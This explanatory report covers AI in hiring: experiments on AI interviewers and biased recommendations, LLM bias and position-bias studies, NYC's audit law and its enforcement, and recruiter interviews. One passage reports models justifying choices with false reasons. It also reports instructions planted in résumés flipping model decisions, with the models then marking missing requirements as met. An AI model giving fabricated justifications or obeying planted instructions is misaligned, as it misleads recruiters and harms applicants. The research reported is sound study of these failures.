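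Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 17% more likely to get a job and stay in it for at least a month. Some of that increase reflects the extra offers, but among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were still 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

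The AI's interviews covered more topics on average and brought out more of the information that recruiters use. After an AI interview, recruiters relied less on the score they gave the interview and more on the applicant's language test. An AI interview differs from an AI recommendation because the recruiter still has to judge what the applicant said.

The results come from one recruitment company and one type of entry-level work. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7% of interviews. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory role at the company after the study ended.

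Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared the scores that professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool gave to the same 1,019 interviews, in which applicants for technology jobs recorded answers to set questions. A year later, the researchers checked the applicants' LinkedIn profiles. Among applicants with the same recruiter score, those whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 6.8 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role. Among applicants with the same AI score, the recruiters' scores added only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

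One explanation is that recruiters formed an opinion too early. Their scores for the first answer correlated at more than 0.8 with their scores for each later one, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, so the later human scores added little information. A recruiter who overrides the AI because of a poor first answer may be relying on one piece of evidence instead of five.

The comparison is weaker evidence against recruiters than it seems. The AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Each human evaluator scored about 250 interviews, so if each interview had one human score, the result depends on about four people. Measuring success by who found a new job may also favour the AI, because most of America's 100 largest companies use the tool. Some applicants may have found jobs because other employers' software gave the same answers high scores.

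Avery and colleagues also found that requiring a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out. A firm could therefore choose more accurately among the remaining applicants and still hire worse employees than before.

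## Reviewers who followed racially biased hiring recommendations

A hiring tool can pick well-qualified people and still discriminate by consistently favouring one racial group among equally good applicants. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether human reviewers correct such a tool in *No Thoughts Just AI*. Most of the reviewers' shortlists reproduced the tool's bias, whichever group it favoured.

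### Five candidates in four minutes

The researchers recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 of them. The decisions covered 16 occupations, including well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner and poorly paid jobs such as housekeeper and usher. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview.

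Four of the five candidates were qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. GPT-4o wrote their work histories, and the researchers used those that 40 other people had rated most similar in quality. The candidates' names and memberships signalled their race. The fifth candidate was a decoy whose experience came from a different occupation.

Choosing three of the four qualified candidates meant taking two from one group and one from the other. The main measure was therefore how often a shortlist had a white majority.

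Participants made the first decision without AI. For the next three decisions, a simulated AI put a tick or a cross beside each candidate. A neutral AI ticked one candidate from each group. A severely biased AI ticked both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased AI favoured one group at a rate the researchers had measured in three real language models that match résumés with job descriptions. Those models mostly preferred white candidates, but some participants saw the same degree of bias in the opposite direction.

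### Shortlists that copied the AI

The table shows how often the AI's recommendations favoured white candidates, and the estimated share of participants' shortlists that did.

| AI's recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Poorly paid jobs: AI | Poorly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
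| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants chose candidates from the two groups at about the same rate when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. When it was severely biased, they followed it slightly less closely, but their shortlists were still far more lopsided than under moderate bias.

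The often-quoted figure of 90% is the share of shortlists that favoured the AI's preferred group, not the share of recommendations that people accepted. If participants drew up 100 shortlists for well-paid jobs from 200 white and 200 Black candidates, all qualified, they would select about 75% of each group without AI. With an AI that severely favours white candidates, they would select 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the Black ones. With a moderately biased AI, the figures would be 88% and 63%.

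### What participants thought of the advice

About half of the participants called the AI's recommendations good, but those who rated them as poor were also influenced by them. When the AI severely favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than they were without AI.

Some participants said the recommendations had been unimportant to them. Severe bias that matched common stereotypes, favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs and non-white candidates for poorly paid ones, changed these participants' choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias against the stereotypes changed them by 49 points. The researchers think that people recognise the familiar kind of bias more easily. Wilson said in the University of Washington's account of the study, "Unless bias is obvious, people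 were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

This part of the analysis was exploratory. Participants rated the advice after making their choices, so some may have called it unimportant because they had already decided to ignore it. Participants' hiring experience, familiarity with AI in recruitment, and beliefs about race and status did not help predict their choices.

### Why no single shortlist looks wrong

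Suppose a participant hiring a construction manager picks the two white candidates the AI recommended and one of the two Black candidates. All three can do the job, one candidate had to be rejected, and the shortlist includes both groups. A manager who reads the rejected Black candidate's résumé will find someone just as good, but the same would be true if the participant had rejected a white candidate.

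The usual test of overreliance, whether the person followed wrong advice, fails here because no single recommendation was wrong. The harm appears only when the decisions are taken together, since people with the biased AI treated the groups unequally, while people working alone would have treated them about equally.

Each participant saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations and one set of severely biased ones, so nobody could notice a pattern. A recruiter who kept count would need about 30 shortlists for an 80% chance of distinguishing the moderate bias from luck. If the AI favoured one group in only 52% of shortlists, the recruiter would need about 4,900. Few recruiters handle that many, so only someone with the whole firm's records could find the smaller bias. This is one argument for legally required audits.

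### An implicit association test as a safeguard

Participants also took an implicit association test, in which they quickly sorted words such as "competent" and "unskilled" along with faces or surnames from two racial groups. Someone who sorts faster when white faces share a key with high-status words is said to associate the two. Some employers use these tests in unconscious bias training. The researchers randomly assigned participants to take the test before or after screening the candidates.

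When participants took the test first, they chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype about 13% more often. They chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for well-paid jobs and Asian candidates less often for poorly paid jobs.

The evidence for this safeguard is weak. The order of the tasks had a significant overall effect that depended on the status of the job (*p* = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The researchers also didn't report that the effect depended on what the AI recommended, so the test may have shifted people's preferences in general without making them more sceptical of the AI. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices. The University of Washington's statement that "bias dropped 13%" therefore overstates the results.

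A general effort to counter stereotypes also helps only if the AI's bias matches them. If the AI already favours Black candidates for well-paid jobs, the same effort makes the shortlists more lopsided.

### How much the experiment says about recruiters

The participants were members of the public with little at stake. They picked the unqualified decoy in 15% of the original decisions, and the researchers excluded those decisions as signs of inattention. Professional recruiters might read more carefully, but they also work under time pressure, and the four-minute limit roughly matched the time they spend on real résumés.

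The AI was also easy to follow because the candidates were equally qualified. A reviewer who gives the AI's recommendation even a little weight will use it to break a tie, and has no reason to expect a worse hire as a result. The same reviewer might well override the AI if it preferred a clearly weaker candidate. The results therefore apply best to close calls, which are common when hundreds of people apply for one job. The participants also had no information on how accurate the AI was, unlike the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

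All the candidates were men, so the experiment can't show what happens when race and gender biases combine. A follow-up could vary the candidates' quality. It could also measure whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups than for others, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends.

### Danish recruiters and an AI that favoured men

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied professional recruiters and found a more hopeful result. Their data covered 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an algorithm recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The algorithm, which was not a chatbot, scored how well each CV matched the job advertisement. Recruiters could skip the algorithm's list or look through it before searching the database themselves.

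The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means recruiters contacted both at the same rate. If recruiters contact 8 in every 1,000 women and 10 in every 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.8.

| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
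| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |

Women did worst when the algorithm chose alone. It may have learned from decisions made when recruiters could still see names and photographs. During the study, the search results hid names, photographs and gender, so recruiters couldn't easily have balanced their lists on purpose.

This may be consistent with the findings of Wilson and colleagues, whose participants copied the AI's bias. The candidates whom Danish recruiters picked from the AI's list had a ratio of 0.791, between the algorithm's own figure and that of recruiters who skipped the list, as one would expect if the list shifted recruiters' choices towards its bias. Their combined figure was higher because of the candidates they found afterwards through their own searches, for whom the ratio was 0.876. Wilson and colleagues' participants couldn't look beyond the five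 candidates they were given.

The comparison is also weaker evidence than an experiment because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. If they used it more often in fields where many women work, the ratio would be higher even if the list had no effect. The job mix could therefore explain the small gap between 0.813 and 0.854. It doesn't explain the whole shortage of women, since men were over-represented in 85% of the 87 job categories relative to the CVs in the same category.

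### How biased are current models?

Wilson and colleagues set their moderate level of bias using language models from 2023 and 2024. Newer LLMs show much less bias in response to names, and the remaining bias is often in the opposite direction.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 LLMs about 24,000 pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names, and asked whether to invite each one to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with typically white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. The gap was slightly smaller, at 1.6 points, among large American employers in a field experiment. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March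 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender.

The researchers suspect that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and then became more precise. A recruiter can't tell from one rejection which way a tool is biased. A recruiter who assumes that it is biased against Black applicants, and compensates, could add to a bias in their favour.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 comparisons between demographic groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For hiring, the results ruled out even a small penalty for Black names in rankings.

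The researchers also showed how an audit can mislead. When the models ranked four applications that differed only in the name, they declared a tie every time. The models usually identified the request as a test of fairness when asked what it was for. This doesn't prove that they were hiding a preference, because they also declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. But a tie between otherwise identical applications is weak evidence of how a model will rank real ones, so the researchers based their ranking results on applicants who also differed in quality.

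A hiring tool can pass a test for bias in shortlisting and still treat groups differently at another stage. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five LLMs, most of them several years old, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Average estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher for the men's versions than for the women's, although the work history, education and skills were the same. On a salary of $60,000, that is about $600 to $1,700. A recruiter would see one plausible figure and have nothing to compare it with. Names and pronouns accounted for only part of the gap, because the researchers had also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic".

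Some differences in how AI models assess applicants don't favour any group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed almost a million résumé summaries by four older models. Changing the applicant's name hardly affected the facts in a summary, but in rare cases it changed the sentence on how well the person suited the job. An applicant could get a worse assessment with one name than with another from the same group. This wouldn't show up in averages by race or gender, and the recruiter would see only an accurate summary with a lukewarm last sentence.

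### Can the models find the better candidate?

A model that treats every group equally may still choose badly. Castleman, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), using pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and one to three more. Nine LLMs from 2024 and 2025 were asked to pick the better candidate but could decline to choose. The table shows how often five of them picked correctly. The ranges show how this rate varied depending on whether Claude or Gemini had generated the résumés.

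| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most failures were refusals to choose. GPT-5, for example, picked the weaker candidate in only about a tenth of its errors. A refusal is fairly harmless if both résumés then go to a recruiter, but many screening systems require a ranking. If GPT-5 declined to choose in 12 of 100 close pairs and the software broke those ties at random, about six weaker candidates would rank above stronger ones. The recruiter couldn't tell from the ranking that part of it was random.

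When the candidates were equally qualified, the right answer was to decline to choose. Most of the models picked someone in more than 10% of these pairs once the résumés signalled race and gender. Without that option to decline, the models chose white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

Larger and newer models did better on the test, so current ones may beat these scores. But accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the researchers used anonymised real résumés from Reddit, which were messier than the generated ones.

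### Pass marks that hide missing qualifications

Roy and colleagues found that LLMs' judgements of résumés depend on the form of the answer as well as the model. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India by adding or removing specific qualifications, and had 15 experts check that the changes made candidates stronger or weaker as intended. Four LLMs judged the résumés in several ways. The table shows the percentage of jobs for which the model's judgement became less favourable after the researchers removed three required qualifications.

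| Model | Pass or fail | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 100% |

For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé an average score of 72, which fell to 59.5 when the résumé lacked three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A recruiter who saw only the word "shortlist" could not tell that anything was missing. The score would at least show that this candidate was weaker than others.

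The same score can also mean different things depending on the model. The score that best separated each model's passes from its fails ranged from 53 to 73. A firm that switched models but kept its old cut-off could start rejecting people it would previously have interviewed, and to the recruiter the applicants would simply seem weaker.

Asking about each requirement separately didn't solve the problem either. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but only 26% to 87% of missing ones. A recruiter might therefore see a tick beside a skill that the résumé doesn't mention.

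Names made little difference in these tests. Roy and colleagues found that Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes had no significant effect. With names common in the United States, only Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores differed significantly. It gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

### The advantage of being listed last, or first

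The order of the résumés had a much larger effect. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it 58% more often. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be picked when it came last.

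Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite in their five models. Applicants listed first gained an average of 0.11 places in a ranking of four, or one place in every nine rankings. This effect was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured in the rankings. Since the favored position varies, a firm can't correct for this by always adding points for candidates in a certain position.

An audit that compares racial groups would probably miss this fault, because people of every race can appear first or last. But if the software lists applicants by the date they applied, the model could consistently favour late applicants, and the recruiter would see only that the best candidates seemed to apply near the deadline.

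*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to ask the model several times with the candidates in a different random order each time. With two candidates, a firm can run both orders and accept the result only if the same person wins both times. If the winner changes, a recruiter should compare the two résumés without the model's recommendation.

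### Reasons that don't match the decision

A recruiter who doubts a recommendation will often check the model's stated reason first. Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes described two candidates as equally qualified, then justified choosing one with a false reason, such as better formatting when both résumés had similar layouts. The recruiter would have to open both résumés to discover this, and few would bother over a point as minor as formatting.

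Attempts to manipulate the model, such as instructions planted in a résumé, can also distort the reasons it gives for its decisions. Roy and colleagues tested such instructions and unauthorised requests from staff. In all 93 cases where an attempt reversed the model's decision, a new fault appeared in its justification. This happened in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same.

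Some of these faults were visible contradictions, such as a rejection whose explanation supported shortlisting the candidate. In other cases, the model changed its assessment to fit the new decision and marked a missing requirement as met. The recruiter would then see no contradiction and would have to check the résumé for that requirement to find the error.

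## New York City's audit law and recruiters' view of their own control

Counting the results of many hiring decisions can reveal bias that no single shortlist shows. In July 2023, New York City began to require such counts, called bias audits, from employers that use AI to choose among job applicants. A bias audit tests whether a hiring tool selects or scores demographic groups at different rates. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first place in the world to make bias audits of commercial software compulsory.

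New York City's audit law, Local Law 144, applies only when a hiring tool's output carries enough weight in the decision. Employers largely judge for themselves whether it does, and few have published an audit. Interviews with 22 American recruiters suggest that people who use these tools may also underestimate how much AI influences them.

### What employers must do

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains what software it covers in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rule applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a "simplified output" about a candidate, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. It doesn't apply to software that only transcribes an interview or converts a résumé from a PDF.

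An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build or run the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary on its website that gives the number of applicants and the results by sex, race and combinations of the two.

Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available. The rule states that employers don't have to offer one, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this provision as a right to opt out.

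Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, so the cost of ignoring it is unclear.

### Working out an impact ratio

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and 60 men and 40 women move forward. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67.

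American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In one of the worked examples in the department's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 compared with Hispanic men. Under Local Law 144, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so the ratio would have doubled if three more of them had scored well.

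When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss bias among the top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

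Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Imagine ten employers, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them advance 30 men and 30 women, and the tenth advances 30 men and 10 women. The pooled ratio is 0.93, and all ten can publish it, including the tenth, whose own ratio is 0.33.

### What the ratio can't show

An auditor doesn't have to check whether high scorers turn out to be good employees. A tool that gave every applicant a random score would do well in a large audit, because about half of each group would score above the median, but it would be useless for choosing staff.

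The audit also doesn't show whether recruiters follow the tool. Suppose a tool recommends 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and recruiters add ten women it passed over. An auditor who counts recommendations gets a ratio of 0.67, which doesn't reflect the recruiters' correction. Counting the people who moved forward instead gives a ratio of 1 and hides the tool's bias. The rule allows both kinds of selection rate. To learn whether human review reduces bias or adds to it, an employer would need both figures, as in the Danish study of recruiters and their search tool.

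Age and disability are missing too, because the law requires results only for sex and race.

### How much weight is enough

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rule, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement.

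The second condition has odd results. If an AI score counts for 20% of a decision and ten other criteria count for 8% each, the law applies. If the score counts for 45% and an interview counts for 55%, the law doesn't apply.

A score's official weight can also differ from its real influence. An employer might give 40% of the weight to an AI score and 60% to an interview, both out of 10. If the interviewers give everyone a 7 or an 8 while the AI scores range from 2 to 10, the interview can separate two candidates by at most 0.6 points and the AI score by up to 3.2. The AI would then largely determine the ranking, but the tool would fall outside the law because the interview officially counts for more.

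Many recruiters don't use explicit weights. An employer may tell them to treat the AI as one opinion among several, but experiments on biased advice suggest people can follow it closely anyway. Whether the law applies then depends on how much the recruiters rely on the tool, which few employers measure.

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains that companies can treat themselves as exempt from the audit law if human managers play the main role in decisions. It also describes proposed state laws that would close this gap. Jacob Metcalf, one of Wright's co-authors, said that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law covers them, as the accountants' society NYSSCPA (2024) reported. The city's original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools.

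The discretion has some limits. Under the department's rule, a tool used only for early screening still needs an audit. If recruiters open only the highest-scoring applications, the employer has relied on the score alone to reject the rest. On a plain reading, the law then applies, however carefully the recruiters read the applications they open.

### Few published audits

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%).

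The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used AI, or may have decided that their tools weren't covered. Others may have sent notices by email, hidden the audit in an obscure part of their websites, or never heard of the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

An employer can also commission an audit and keep the results private if it dislikes them. A bad ratio could help applicants sue, so an employer might prefer to risk a fine. Published audits therefore probably look better than unpublished ones.

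Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, although the law wouldn't cover all of it. The law requires yearly audits, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

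Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with Wright and colleagues' data, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because a typical report in that study contained about 30 ratios, and 4% of 30 is roughly one low ratio per report. Some low ratios will be due to chance, particularly for small groups. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons of men and women alone.

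Missing data make the results less certain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Let *s* be the number selected from a group, *n* the number of applicants known to belong to it and *x* the number whose group is unknown. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between

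*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose an employer selected 40 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants were of unknown race, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. With the white rate held at 50%, the ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues used this method to calculate that, in the worst case, the true ratio was below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

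Some audits contained so little evidence that they gave employers little reason to believe their tools were fair. Auditors may use artificial test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for most applicants.

### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes one caller who was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of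 how many employers comply.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The department had taken the 32 companies from researchers' and campaigners' lists of employers with published audits, so its review could not catch an employer that had not published one.

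The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and yearly checks on audits. But it declined to look systematically for violations beyond those raised in complaints, to study why there were so few complaints, or to investigate all the problems the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper reports the same main figures.

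Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. Algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. More investigators could check whether employers follow the rules, but they would still have to establish how much weight employers give a tool, and recruiters may not be able to tell them.

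### Recruiters who felt in charge

Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 people who hired staff in the United States. The participants ranged from junior recruiters to company executives, worked in eight sectors, and had all used generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, in hiring. The interviews lasted about an hour. To get beyond general opinions, the researchers asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire.

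Nearly all the recruiters felt they made the decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" A recruitment director said his team didn't use AI for any "real decisions".

Their descriptions of their work were less clear-cut. One recruiter called her AI screening tool a time-saving filter and said she didn't have to double-check which candidates it removed. Another recruiter's AI agent approved 15% of applicants, and she moved them to the next stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she had given the agent its instructions and was responsible for the result. But if the agent rejected a good candidate, she would be accountable for a decision she hadn't examined and would have no chance to notice the mistake.

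In both examples, AI selects candidates, so a New York employer that used it this way would probably need an audit. The researchers' more original finding is about AI that never recommends anyone.

### Decisions shaped before anyone applies

Participants used generative AI to write job requirements, interview questions and rubrics for scoring candidates, and to summarise résumés and interviews. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" of hiring decisions because it influenced both the criteria and the evidence while recruiters saw each task as routine.

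The job description affects who applies. If an LLM drafts it to require five years of experience when two would do, a strong candidate with three may not apply, and nobody at the firm will know. The rubric then determines what counts as a good interview. Suppose candidate A scores 4 out of 5 on each of six relevant criteria, totaling 24, and candidate B scores 23. The LLM has added a seventh criterion, experience of presenting to executives, which the job doesn't require. A scores 2 on it and B scores 5, so B wins by 28 to 26. The LLM's criterion changed the result, although the interviewers gave every score and the AI recommended nobody.

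The recruitment director's team had a similar problem. An AI-written rubric included an item that didn't belong, and the staff missed it because it was about seventh on the list. They hadn't asked candidates about it, and it led to inappropriate rankings. The director wanted his team to check for this kind of error.

One recruiter had software summarise each candidate's answers and put the summary in the file for the hiring manager. The full transcript was available, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to read it. If the summary omits a candidate's explanation for leaving a job after three months, the manager may reject the candidate for leaving so soon, even though the candidate explained it in the interview.

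This kind of influence is hard to measure, because recruiters who have always worked from an AI-written rubric have no earlier, unaided judgements to compare with their later ones. An experimenter would need other recruiters to assess the same candidates with a rubric written by a person.

Local Law 144 probably doesn't cover most of this work. A rubric describes the job and doesn't score or classify any candidate, so an auditor can't calculate a selection rate for it. An employer could publish a sound audit of its scoring tool while an unaudited LLM chose the criteria for every interview.

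### Pressure to use it, and what it brought

Many participants had little real choice about using AI. One company had set a corporate goal of using more AI the following year, and managers had to find ways to meet it. Other participants feared falling behind competitors or colleagues who worked faster.

Participants said AI had added to the pressure by making it easy to apply for unsuitable jobs, so recruiters used AI to filter the extra applications. They also became suspicious of résumés that matched the advertisement too well, and one treated words in bold as a warning sign. Some relied instead on "gut instinct" and "vibe checks". This could bring back the personal bias that several participants hoped AI would remove, and a well-qualified applicant could be rejected for having a polished résumé.

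AI sometimes corrected a recruiter's prejudice. One executive was reluctant to consider a woman whom a colleague knew, but hired her after ChatGPT shortlisted her and she did well on a test.

Several participants described losing skills, or never acquiring them. One used ChatGPT to write technical screening questions and admitted that she was "just reading from a prompter". She thought she would have learned much more from proper training. A recruiter with a year's experience was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Junior recruiters who never learn to write a good rubric will be less able to spot flaws in one. But others had learned from AI, including a recruiter who could now write Excel formulas that ChatGPT had first written for her.

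Participants disagreed about how much time AI saved. One said it could save 60% of the day, while another complained that writing a detailed prompt took longer than doing the task. Few said it had improved hiring. One recruiter said that nobody's placements had "gone through the roof", and that more new hires were leaving because AI had made weak candidates look good on paper.

### What 22 interviews can support

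The interviews show how AI can influence hiring without recommending anyone, but not how often this happens. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn, and only 19 took part. The other three participants came through personal contacts and referrals. Participants had to have used generative AI, so the sample excludes recruiters who had avoided it. People with strong opinions may also have been more willing to talk.

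The study relies on what participants remembered and were willing to disclose, and three withheld some details because of company policy. The researchers have good evidence that some recruiters' accounts were inconsistent. But they didn't observe any hiring or compare decisions made with and without AI, so they can't say how many candidates would have got a different result without it. A recruiter who barely edits an AI-written rubric may have read it carefully and found it good.

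The evidence on lost skills and poor hires is weaker still. Nobody tested the recruiters' skills before and after they began using AI, and most of the pessimistic quotations about results come from one person. The large experiments with AI interviewers found that recruiters could choose better candidates with AI. However, those systems gathered new information, while the tools discussed in the interviews with recruiters mostly reorganised what the firm already had.

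### Europe's rule and the Workday case

The European Union's AI Act deals with overreliance more directly than Local Law 144. It classifies AI for recruitment as high-risk, and Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postpone this requirement for hiring tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

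Knowing that they rely on AI may not lead recruiters to rely on it less. The recruiter who compared herself to someone reading from a prompter knew she was relying on ChatGPT and carried on. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that rules requiring human oversight don't adequately protect people's judgement from AI's influence. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and don't profile individuals, so an AI that writes rubrics might escape its rules too.

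US courts may have to decide who is responsible when software influences a recruiter. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case that began in 2023, job applicants accuse the software company Workday of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, and more than 15,000 people have joined. She has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a June 2026 ruling also allowed claims under California law to proceed.

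On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and not to let the other claims proceed as class actions. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective.

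Applicants can seldom find such evidence themselves, because a rejection email doesn't show whether software ranked them 5th or 500th. They would at least learn from a notice like New York's that an employer had used a tool, but a New York audit wouldn't help with the age claim. Employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The hearing on Workday's request to break up the collective is due on 9 March 2027.

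## How firms check AI output and whether the checks work

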